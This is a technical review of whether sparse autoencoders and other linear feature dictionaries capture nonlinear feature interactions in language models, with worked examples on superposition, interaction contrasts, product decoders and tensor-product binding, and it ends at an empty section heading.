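# Nonlinear feature interactions in language models: whether interpretability methods capture them and how to test for them

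## Features, directions and sparse dictionaries

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain the model's outputs using those numbers. Much of this research assumes that each property of the text that the model represents, such as being in French or having an angry speaker, contributes its own fixed vector, and that the model's internal state is the sum of these vectors. A nonlinear feature interaction occurs when two properties together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

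### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every token position it holds a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, the activation vector. The vector changes as it passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: it computes a weight for each earlier position and brings in a mixture of their contents according to those weights. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as

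$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Each part adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts so far, so one can always split it into these contributions.

The contributions themselves are nonlinear. An MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Attention weights come from products of vectors followed by an exponential. Most models also rescale the vector by its own size before each MLP and attention layer. Barez and colleagues leave this normalization out of their equations, arguing that for a fixed input it is close to a linear map plus a constant. That is a fair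 simplification for describing a single run, but changing the activation in an experiment also changes the scaling factor.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{l_i} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$. This conversion is nonlinear, so raising a logit by the same amount twice can change the probability by different amounts. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the top logit by one unit increases its token's probability to 0.84, and raising it by another unit increases the probability only to 0.94.

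### Features as directions

A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors. If feature $i$ is present with strength $z_i$ and has direction $a_i$, then

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i a_i.$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement of the idea. Readers often miss its caveat that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input text, and that only the step from features to activation vector is linear.

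The hypothesis has a weak version, in which some features have directions, and a strong version, in which all of them do and the activation vector is only their sum. The evidence favors the weak version. A linear probe (a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries) can detect many properties, and adding a single direction to the activations can shift what a model writes. Neither result establishes the strong version, since a probe that detects sentiment doesn't show what the rest of the vector contains. Barez and colleagues list several kinds of counterexample, including nonlinear feature interactions, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

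The word "linear" is also ambiguous in a second way. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers each feature's strength (*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*). The direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that best detects it. For example, if the storage directions of "cat" and "happy" overlap, a probe for "cat" can still be exact as long as it is at right angles to the storage direction of "happy".

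### Three features in two dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis says that models represent many more features than that, and do so by letting the directions overlap. Suppose that a model has two dimensions for three features, namely that the text is French, that it is a question and that it concerns chess. Space the directions evenly around a circle:

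$$a_{\text{French}} = (1, 0), \quad a_{\text{question}} = (-0.5, 0.87), \quad a_{\text{chess}} = (-0.5, -0.87).$$

To read a feature back, take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction.

| Features present | Stored vector | French reading | Question reading | Chess reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French, question | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
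| French, question, chess | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero and the feature is recovered exactly. When two are present, both readings drop to half their true value. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. This overlap is called interference, and it causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store and recover five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features in opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five in a pentagon.

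A nonlinear readout is enough to make the joint effect of linearly stored features differ from the sum of their separate effects. The features in the table are all stored linearly, but after the ReLU the French reading is 1 for French alone, 0 for a question alone and 0.5 for both, whereas adding the separate effects would give 1.

Garg and colleagues proved bounds on how many dimensions superposition needs to represent $m$ features when at most $k$ are present at a time. If the decoding may be nonlinear, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ suffices. If each feature must be linearly readable to within a fixed error, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice and nearly that many are necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the number of dimensions needed grows much faster with $k$ when features must be linearly readable.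 These results establish what is possible, but it is still a hypothesis that large models use superposition. The observation that usually motivates this hypothesis, that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, can have other causes.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of directions, a program might find the directions without anyone naming the features beforehand. A linear feature dictionary is a set of directions whose sparse weighted sum approximates an activation vector, and the usual way to get one is to train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has an encoder that turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, most of it zeros, and a decoder that turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the form given by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*,

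$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + S(z),$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty $S$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction. Many papers call latents "features". The two words stay apart here because a latent is a unit of a trained tool, and it may or may not match anything the model represents.

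SAEs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. The original design uses a ReLU for $\sigma$ and penalizes the sum of the latent activations (an L1 penalty), which also shrinks the activations of clearly relevant latents. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries, commonly 32 to 150, and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero, and penalizes the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations.

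As a small example, let the activation be $x = (1.4, 1.8, 0.2)$ and the decoder bias be $b_{\text{dec}} = (0.1, 0, -0.2)$. The encoder then acts on $x - b_{\text{dec}} = (1.3, 1.8, 0.4)$. For simplicity, let each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction.

- Latent A has direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and encoder bias −0.22. Its activation is $0.78 + 1.44 - 0.22 = 2.0$.
- Latent B has direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and encoder bias −0.9. Its activation is $1.08 + 0.32 - 0.9 = 0.5$.
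- Latent C has direction $(0, 0, 1)$ and encoder bias −0.6. The sum is −0.2, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

Let every other latent come out at zero as well. The decoder then adds up what remains:

$$\hat{x} = 2.0\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0, -0.2) = (1.3, 1.9, 0.2).$$

The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is $(0.1, -0.1, 0)$, with a squared length of 0.02.

This report refers repeatedly to two relatives of the SAE, transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). A crosscoder, as *fmxcoders* (2026) describes it, encodes the activations of several layers into one shared set of latents and reconstructs each layer's activations from those latents with a separate decoder.

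### Ablation, clamping and steering

A latent that lights up on French text may have no influence on what the model does next. To find out, researchers change the activation in the middle of a run and watch the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, start from an exact identity,

$$x = \sum_i z_i v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, $b$ is the decoder bias and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. Because the error term stays in the sum, an experimenter can change one latent and leave everything else in the vector as it was.

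Ablation removes a latent's contribution. In the example above, ablating latent A subtracts $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ and leaves $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$. Mean-ablation, a milder variant, replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. Clamping sets the activation to a chosen value, whatever it was before. Clamping latent B at 3 adds the missing 2.5 units of its direction and gives $(1.4, 3.3, 2.2)$. Steering adds a set multiple of a direction to the existing vector, so steering by 3 units of B's direction gives $(1.4, 3.6, 2.6)$. The difference between clamping and steering is small here because B started at 0.5, but it grows when the starting activation varies a lot between texts.

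When directions overlap, none of the three operations fully isolates a single feature. For example, adding one unit of A's direction to $x$ and running the encoder again raises B's activation from 0.5 to 0.98, even though B was not edited directly.

The readout is the number measured at the end. Marks and colleagues often used a difference of log-probabilities, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" after "The teacher". Their experiments on subject-verb agreement also give a reason to keep the error term. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, about 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. This comparison favors the dictionary, as the researchers acknowledge, because each error term is a whole vector and each neuron is a single number. Performance fell severely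 when they removed the error terms in the residual stream, which shows that the dictionary had missed something the model relies on.

### Scoring a dictionary

The simplest score is mean squared error, the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over many activations (some papers divide by the number of dimensions as well). Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so most papers report the fraction of variance unexplained,

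$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Variance explained is one minus this.

A high percentage of variance explained can be misleading when most of the variance lies along one direction. This happens in some models because a few activation entries are extremely large. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

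The other common scores look at the model's predictions. Cross-entropy is the average of minus the log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. One replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ during the run and sees how much the cross-entropy rises. To put the rise on a scale, researchers compare it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

$$\text{cross-entropy recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

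The score is 95% if the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 9.0 with the activation deleted. High percentages are easy to reach because deletion usually raises the loss drastically, so the raw rise of 0.3 is worth reporting as well.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the intact model's, regardless of which token came next. For intact probabilities $p$ and altered probabilities $q$, it is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i / q_i)$, which is zero only when the two agree. If the intact model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the altered model splits it 90 to 10, cross-entropy improves from 0.69 to 0.11 when the favored token comes next. The KL divergence is 0.51, which shows that the alteration distorted the model's behavior.

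None of these scores directly measures how latents combine. The decoder can only add their contributions, so latent A at an activation of 2 contributes $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ whatever latent B's activation. The MLP and attention layers that produced the activation vector were not restricted to addition, and later layers will apply further nonlinear functions to it. The question is whether a sum of separate contributions can adequately represent that vector and, if it cannot, how to detect the failure.

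## What a feature interaction is and where it can arise

To find out whether contributions add, one needs a number that is zero when they do. For two features, that number is the interaction contrast. Let $Y_{ab}$ be any measured outcome, with $a = 1$ if the first feature is present and $a = 0$ if it is absent, and likewise $b$ for the second feature. The contrast is

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

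The interaction is $(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$, the effect of adding the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. Swapping the two features gives the same number. The expanded form, $Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$, adds back the outcome with neither feature because the two subtractions remove it once too often.

Suppose a logit is 3 with neither feature, 5 with the first alone and 4 with the second alone. Under the additive null, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, so the logit with both features would be 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If it is actually 8, the contrast is 8 − 6 = 2.

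Any outcome of the form $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ has a contrast of zero. Contrasts can also be negative, as in the earlier three-feature example, where the French reading after the ReLU has a contrast of 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5. If the outcome is a vector, one computes the contrast entry by entry.

### Encoding, computation and readout

A nonzero contrast can arise in the encoding, in the computation or in the readout.

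An interaction in the encoding appears in the activation vector itself. Suppose that making a text French shifts the vector by $u$ and turning it into a question shifts it by $v$. If doing both shifts it by $u + v$, the contrast is the zero vector. If doing both shifts it by $u + v + w$, the contrast is $w$, a component that appears only when the text is both French and a question.

An interaction can arise in the computation even when the vector is additive, if a later layer responds to the two features together in a way that it doesn't respond to either one alone. Whether an interaction is in the encoding or the computation depends on the layer under study, because whatever one layer computes becomes part of the encoding at the next.

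The readout can create an interaction even when everything before it is additive. Two features that each add one unit to a logit don't interact on the logit scale, but they usually do on the probability scale, because softmax is nonlinear.

When an experimenter edits the text and measures a probability, the encoding, the computation in the later layers, and the softmax may all contribute to the result. Adding $u$ and $v$ directly to the activation vector excludes the encoding, since the edited vector is additive by construction. Measuring a logit excludes the softmax. Doing both leaves only the computation in the later layers. A contrast measured at the output is weak evidence that a model stores features nonlinearly, because only the encoding bears on that claim.

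### AND and XOR from one neuron

A single neuron is enough to produce an interaction from features that the model stores linearly. Let features $a$ and $b$ lie along directions $u$ and $v$ of length one, at right angles to each other, so that the stored vector is $x = a u + b v$. Give a neuron the weights $u + v$ and a bias of −1. Its output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((u + v)\cdot x - 1\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

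| $a$ | $b$ | Stored vector | $a + b - 1$ | AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ | XOR: $a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | $u$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | $v$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | $u + v$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrast | | $0$ | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The contrast is zero for both the stored vector and the weighted sum inside the neuron, and becomes 1 only after the ReLU. The neuron computes AND, which is 1 when both features are present. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one is present, needs no second neuron because the residual stream carries $a$ and $b$ past the MLP, so a later weighted sum can add them and subtract twice the neuron's output.

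No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can compute XOR, even with a threshold applied afterwards. For any function $g(a, b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, the sums $g(1,1) + g(0,0)$ and $g(1,0) + g(0,1)$ are equal, so $g$ cannot be below a threshold at both $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ and above it at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, as XOR requires.

AND is easier, since $a + b > 1.5$ only when both features are present. A linear probe can therefore detect French questions without error in a vector that has no component for the combination. The expression $(a + b)/2 - 1/4$ also estimates the value of AND to within 0.25 in every cell. No weighted sum has a smaller maximum error, because a weighted sum has no interaction contrast, and the errors in the four cells must account for AND's contrast of 1. A successful probe for a conjunction is therefore poor evidence that the model has computed it.

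Now let the MLP write the neuron's output back into the residual stream along a new direction $w$:

$$x' = a u + b v + \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)\, w.$$

At this layer the contrast of the activation vector is $w$, so the encoding contains an interaction between $a$ and $b$. But $x'$ is also a weighted sum of three fixed directions, one of which represents the feature "both $a$ and $b$". The encoding therefore counts as linear only if the list of features includes this conjunction.

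The example uses orthogonal $u$ and $v$ only for simplicity. If they are not orthogonal, a neuron can compute the same AND with weights equal to the sum of an exact probe for $a$ and an exact probe for $b$.

The strengths of the features matter. If $a$ and $b$ are each only 0.5 when present, the neuron outputs zero in all four cells, so the contrast is zero. If $a$ is 2, the neuron outputs 1 even when $b$ is absent.

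Superposition also produces interactions that serve no purpose. Suppose the storage direction of an unrelated feature $c$ overlaps with the neuron's weights by 0.3. With $b$ absent, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + 0.3c - 1)$, which is 0.3 when $a$ and $c$ are both present and zero for the other three combinations. The contrast between $a$ and $c$ is therefore 0.3, although nothing in the model's task connects them.

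### A product is an extra atom

If features interact in the encoding, it seems natural to let the decoder multiply latents. Such a decoder has the form

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\, d_{ij},$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is a direction for the pair. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, train a decoder of this kind (with products of three latents as well) and describe the new terms as dictionaries over pairs and triples.

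A product term $z_i z_j d_{ij}$ can be written exactly as a linear term. If we define a new latent with activation $z_k = z_i z_j$ and direction $d_k = d_{ij}$, the product term becomes $z_k d_k$, which has the same form as the contribution of any atom (a single direction in a dictionary). Every reconstruction with products is therefore also a reconstruction by a linear dictionary with more atoms. A product decoder may well have a lower error than a linear decoder with the same latents, but that improvement alone cannot show that the model stores anything nonlinearly.

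An ordinary SAE would still need an encoder that produces the activation $z_i z_j$ from the vector $x$. This is easy when the pair's direction is orthogonal to the other active directions, because the dot product of $x$ with that direction then equals $z_i z_j$ (for a direction of length one). It gets harder as the pair's direction overlaps more with the others, so a trained SAE can miss a combination that its decoder could represent.

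The two descriptions differ in how compact they are and in what they show. A dictionary with 16,384 latents, the size that Koromilas and colleagues train, has about 134 million pairs. A linear dictionary could not give each pair its own atom, though it needs extra atoms only for the pairs that matter. A product decoder can build all the pair directions from a small shared set.

The count of active latents also excludes the products of those latents. With 64 active latents, there are 2,016 pairs whose products contribute to the reconstruction. A comparison at equal sparsity therefore gives the product decoder many more terms, although the latents' activations determine the values of the products.

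### The "Starbucks" example

Koromilas and colleagues use the word "Starbucks" to illustrate the case for products. They say an SAE must represent the brand with either its own latent, which hides its parts, or the "star" and "coffee" latents, which can't distinguish the brand from a text where the two merely occur together. They concede that an SAE with enough capacity can have latents for both parts and wholes, with good reconstruction and good interventions. But they still object that such a dictionary doesn't reveal how the whole relates to its parts.

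| Description of "Starbucks" | Active latents | Parts visible | Separates the brand from "star" and "coffee" active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "Starbucks" atom | 1 | No | Yes |
| "Star" and "coffee" atoms | 2 | Yes | No |
| "Star", "coffee" and "Starbucks" atoms | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| "Star" and "coffee" atoms with a product term | 2 | Yes | No |

The product $z_{\text{star}} z_{\text{coffee}}$ cannot tell composition from mere co-occurrence (last row), although that is the reason given for adding it, because it depends only on the two activations. If a sentence about a film star's coffee activates both latents as strongly as "Starbucks" does, the two texts get the same reconstruction. Adding the product moves this reconstruction out of the plane that the two directions span, which may bring it closer to the vector for the brand, but it moves the same way for the film star's coffee.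 In practice, the two latents may rarely be active on the same token unless the brand is there. The encoder would then separate the two cases, and the product would add nothing to that separation.

The example has another weakness. Koromilas and colleagues show a passage about espresso that ends in "Starbucks", where the "star" and "coffee" latents were both active. A standard SAE activated a latent there whose typical tokens are "Apple" and "Google", which they count as a failure to capture the meaning. But Starbucks is a large, well-known company, so a latent for such companies is a reasonable, if broad, description. "Star" is part of the brand's spelling and contributes little to its meaning. The passage shows that the product of the two latents is active on the brand's name, but testing whether the model builds the brand out of those parts would require intervening on them.

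### Interaction and co-occurrence

Co-occurrence is how often two features appear together, and interaction is how the outcome changes when they do. Neither implies the other. If the outcome is $a + b$, the contrast is zero even when 90% of the texts with one feature also have the other. A neuron that computes the AND of two statistically independent features has a contrast of 1.

Co-occurrence limits what one can learn from natural text. If the first feature never appears without the second, the corpus contains no example of $Y_{10}$, and the contrast cannot be computed from it. An intervention can produce the missing combination. Natural texts with both features also tend to differ from other texts in further ways. For example, passages about Starbucks mention prices and shops. So even when the corpus has many examples of all four combinations, something other than the two features may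 cause the contrast.

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the pair terms they had learned only record co-occurrence. For a dictionary trained on GPT-2 small, they measured interaction strength as the length of each pair's direction, scaled by a learned coefficient. They also counted how often both latents were active on the same token in a million texts. The correlation between strength and count was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for their baseline, the covariance of a standard SAE's latents.

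The low correlation counts against the idea that the pair terms copy how often features appear together. It is weaker evidence for composition, because random weights would also have a correlation of about zero with frequency. Every pair has a strength, including pairs that never appear together and whose terms therefore never affect a reconstruction. The covariance baseline isn't a close comparison either, because covariance measures joint activity and was bound to follow the counts.

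### Binding by multiplication

The idea that composition requires multiplication predates language models. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not adequately represent structured objects such as sentences. Smolensky (1990) replied with a construction that could do so, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*.

A sum of word and role vectors doesn't show which word has which role. Let "dog" be the vector (1, 0) and "man" (0, 1), and let the role of biter be (1, 0) and the role of bitten (0, 1). Adding the words and roles gives (2, 2) for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

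Smolensky's solution is to bind each word to its role with a tensor product. For a vector $v$ with $n$ entries and a vector $r$ with $m$ entries, $v \otimes r$ is the list of all $nm$ products $v_i r_j$. A sentence is the sum of its bindings:

$$\text{dog} \otimes \text{biter} + \text{man} \otimes \text{bitten} = (1, 0, 0, 1), \qquad \text{man} \otimes \text{biter} + \text{dog} \otimes \text{bitten} = (0, 1, 1, 0).$$

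The sentences now have different vectors, and finding who bit whom is also simple. We can arrange the four numbers as a table with a row for each entry of the word vector and a column for each entry of the role vector. For "dog bites man", multiplying this table by the biter vector gives (1, 0), the vector for "dog".

With these role vectors, each role has its own slot, as in most networks of the time. For example, NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven blocks of input units, one for each letter position. The tensor product also allows overlapping role vectors, so every unit can help represent every role.

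The equivalence between products and atoms applies here too. The vector for "dog bites man" is a sum of two fixed vectors, so a linear dictionary can describe it if "dog as biter" counts as a feature. Multiplication adds a rule for computing the vector for "otter as biter" from the vectors for "otter" and "biter", even if no sentence has combined them before. A list of separate atoms provides no such rule. Researchers can therefore test for multiplicative binding by checking whether the directions for new combinations follow from the directions of their parts.

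One drawback is size. The tensor product of a 16,384-entry code with itself has about 268 million entries, and Koromilas and colleagues give this as their reason for using a compressed form. Smolensky's construction also left open how a network would learn such representations from data. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes how later researchers built tensor-product operations into recurrent networks and transformers and measured whether this led to an interpretable constituent structure. Such experiments can show that networks are able to use multiplicative binding, but not whether an ordinary language model learns it without these built-in operations.

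### How many features fit

Theory only partly constrains how a model has to store its features, which makes it harder to choose between descriptions. One constraint is the $k^2$ bound of Garg and colleagues, which applies when $k$ features are present at once, are stored linearly and can be read linearly.

The square comes from interference. A probe $p_i$ for feature $i$ gives the reading $\sum_j z_j\,(p_i \cdot a_j)$, so every other feature present disturbs it by its overlap with the probe. For $k$ such disturbances to stay within a total error of $\epsilon$, each overlap has to be below about $\epsilon / k$. The overlaps among $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions are at most about $\sqrt{\log m / d}$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon / k$ gives

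$$d \approx \frac{k^2 \log m}{\epsilon^2}.$$

A nonlinear decoder can avoid the square by searching for the sparse combination of directions that reproduces the entire vector. Garg and colleagues prove that a neuron with a ReLU doesn't get this benefit. For features that are either present or absent, nearly the same bound holds when the probe has a bias and an increasing activation function, because such a function preserves the order of its inputs. A threshold on its output is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the weighted sum.

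A single layer of neurons therefore cannot directly use the densest linear storage. Garg and colleagues note that the question remains open for decoders with two or more layers and for features that the model stores nonlinearly but can read linearly. All their bounds assume linear storage, so they are not evidence that models store features linearly.

### When a dictionary is unique

Even if the activations are exact sums of atoms, two different dictionaries might reproduce them equally well. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that this cannot happen if the activations come from a dictionary of $M$ atoms, with at most $K$ active on any text, and two conditions hold.

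- Different sparse codes give clearly different vectors. Formally, for every list of coefficients $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, $\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$, where $A$ is the matrix of atoms.
- Every set of $K$ features occurs together in some texts, with strengths that vary freely.

Under these conditions, any other dictionary of $M$ atoms that reproduces every activation exactly with at most $K$ active atoms has the same atoms in a different order. Every exact dictionary, whatever its size, needs at least $K$ active atoms on some text, and one with fewer than $M$ atoms needs at least $2K$ on some text.

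Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The person could describe that scene with a single word, "sidewalktree", but would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone. This vocabulary would have as many words as one containing "tree" and "sidewalk", but would require longer descriptions. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, nothing in the data could separate them.

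The requirement that codes differ clearly is hard to meet. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *Superposition Without Interference* that when atoms overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation. They reduced the overlap by penalizing it during SAE training, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to fit the resulting dictionary. When they swapped the latent for one first name with the latent for another, the new name appeared about 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. The gain is modest and comes from a model adapted to the dictionary, so it is only weak evidence of how an unmodified model arranges its features.

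The requirement that all sets of features occur matters most for interactions, because a conjunction violates it. An atom for "French question" is active only when "French" and "question" are too, so the set containing that atom alone never occurs. The uniqueness theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a dictionary that lists two features along with their combination, which is the kind in dispute.

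Peng and colleagues do extend a related result to hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "dog" is active only when its parent "pet" is. Their version covers children with one parent, whereas a conjunction has two. Even with one parent the directions are not unique. Applied to an interaction, their identity reads

$$z_i a_i + z_i z_j\, d_{ij} = (z_i + \lambda z_i z_j)\, a_i + z_i z_j\,(d_{ij} - \lambda a_i)$$

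for any $\lambda \ge 0$. Both sides give the same vector, and the same latents are active on the same texts, but the direction assigned to the pair differs. A researcher who finds a pair direction cannot simply read it as the meaning that the combination adds, since an arbitrary share of the parts may be mixed into it.

In the same work, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In one family of latents for initial letters, whether the part "a" stayed visible in inputs starting with "ab" varied with the size of the SAE. The smallest SAE had a latent for "a" that responded to 96% of these inputs. With 2,048 latents, the "a" latent responded to only 24%, and a separate latent, whose direction mixed "a" and "ab", responded in its place. With 131,072 latents, the "a" latent responded to 95%, and "ab"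 also had its own latent.

They use the largest SAE's latents as a stand-in for the true atoms, which assumes part of what is at issue. They also report that the dip at middle sizes disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. A merged "Starbucks" latent may therefore reflect the dictionary's chosen size and sparsity, and a larger linear dictionary might separate the parts again without any product terms.

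## What linear dictionaries fail to reconstruct

If a model stores a combination of features and a linear dictionary has no atom for it, the combination ends up in the reconstruction error. So does everything else the dictionary misses, such as rare features and badly estimated activations. A large error therefore has many possible explanations, and only some involve an interaction.

The errors of current SAEs are large. Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted a curve to the unexplained variance of SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give as

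$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, m^{-0.317},$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. The formula gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million. Its constant implies that no dictionary, however large, would leave less than 18.6% of the variance unexplained, although this extrapolates beyond the largest SAEs they measured. These errors also matter to the model's predictions. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

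SAEs can leave large errors even on data that contains no interactions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on synthetic activations with 3,200 known feature directions. Three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them matched only 3 of the true directions. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same data. When the features differed in frequency, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%.

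An interaction can also leave no reconstruction error if the dictionary has an atom for the combination of features. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to whether features interact, since it can be large without an interaction and small despite one. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) also reports that reconstruction error and failures of additivity capture different things.

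### How much of the error a linear map predicts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark looked at what the error contains. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens unusually well. This left about 247,000 activations. For each activation $x$, they computed the reconstruction error $\epsilon(x)$ of publicly available SAEs. They then fitted two least-squares regressions on 150,000 activations and evaluated them on the other 97,000:

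- a vector $p$ such that $p \cdot x \approx \lVert \epsilon(x) \rVert^2$, which predicts the squared length of the error
- a matrix $B$ such that $Bx \approx \epsilon(x)$, which predicts the error itself.

Both regressions had an intercept. The first explained 70–95% of the variance in squared length, depending on the SAE, and the second explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector. The abstract reports these results as over 90% of the norm and about half of the vector, which doesn't show how much they vary.

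The matrix $B$ did more than correct for shrinkage in the reconstructions, which were about 10% shorter than the activations. If it had only rescaled $x$, $Bx$ would point in the same direction as $x$, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

The matrix $B$ splits the error into a linear part, $Bx$, and a nonlinear part, $\epsilon(x) - Bx$. With the number of active latents fixed, larger dictionaries had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell only slightly elsewhere. Nonlinear error fell when the SAE could use more active latents.

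To explain this pattern, they model the activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. An SAE learns the most common features, with some mistakes. Its error then has three sources:

$$\epsilon(x) = \text{unlearned features} + \text{dense component} + \text{introduced error}.$$

Introduced error is the SAE's error on the features it did learn. A linear map can pick out unlearned features if their directions are nearly orthogonal to the others, but it should do worse on introduced error because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear. This suggests that the nonlinear part of the error comes mostly from the SAE itself.

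They checked the method on activations whose makeup they knew, using an SAE's outputs as if they were real activations. They hid some latents to imitate unlearned features, and added random noise to the activations to imitate the dense component or to the reconstructions to imitate the introduced error. Their estimates of the two components correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 and 0.90. A similar check that used random directions instead of the SAE's directions failed even without noise, so the method depends on how the directions are arranged. Neither check included a product of features.

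### Where an interaction would go

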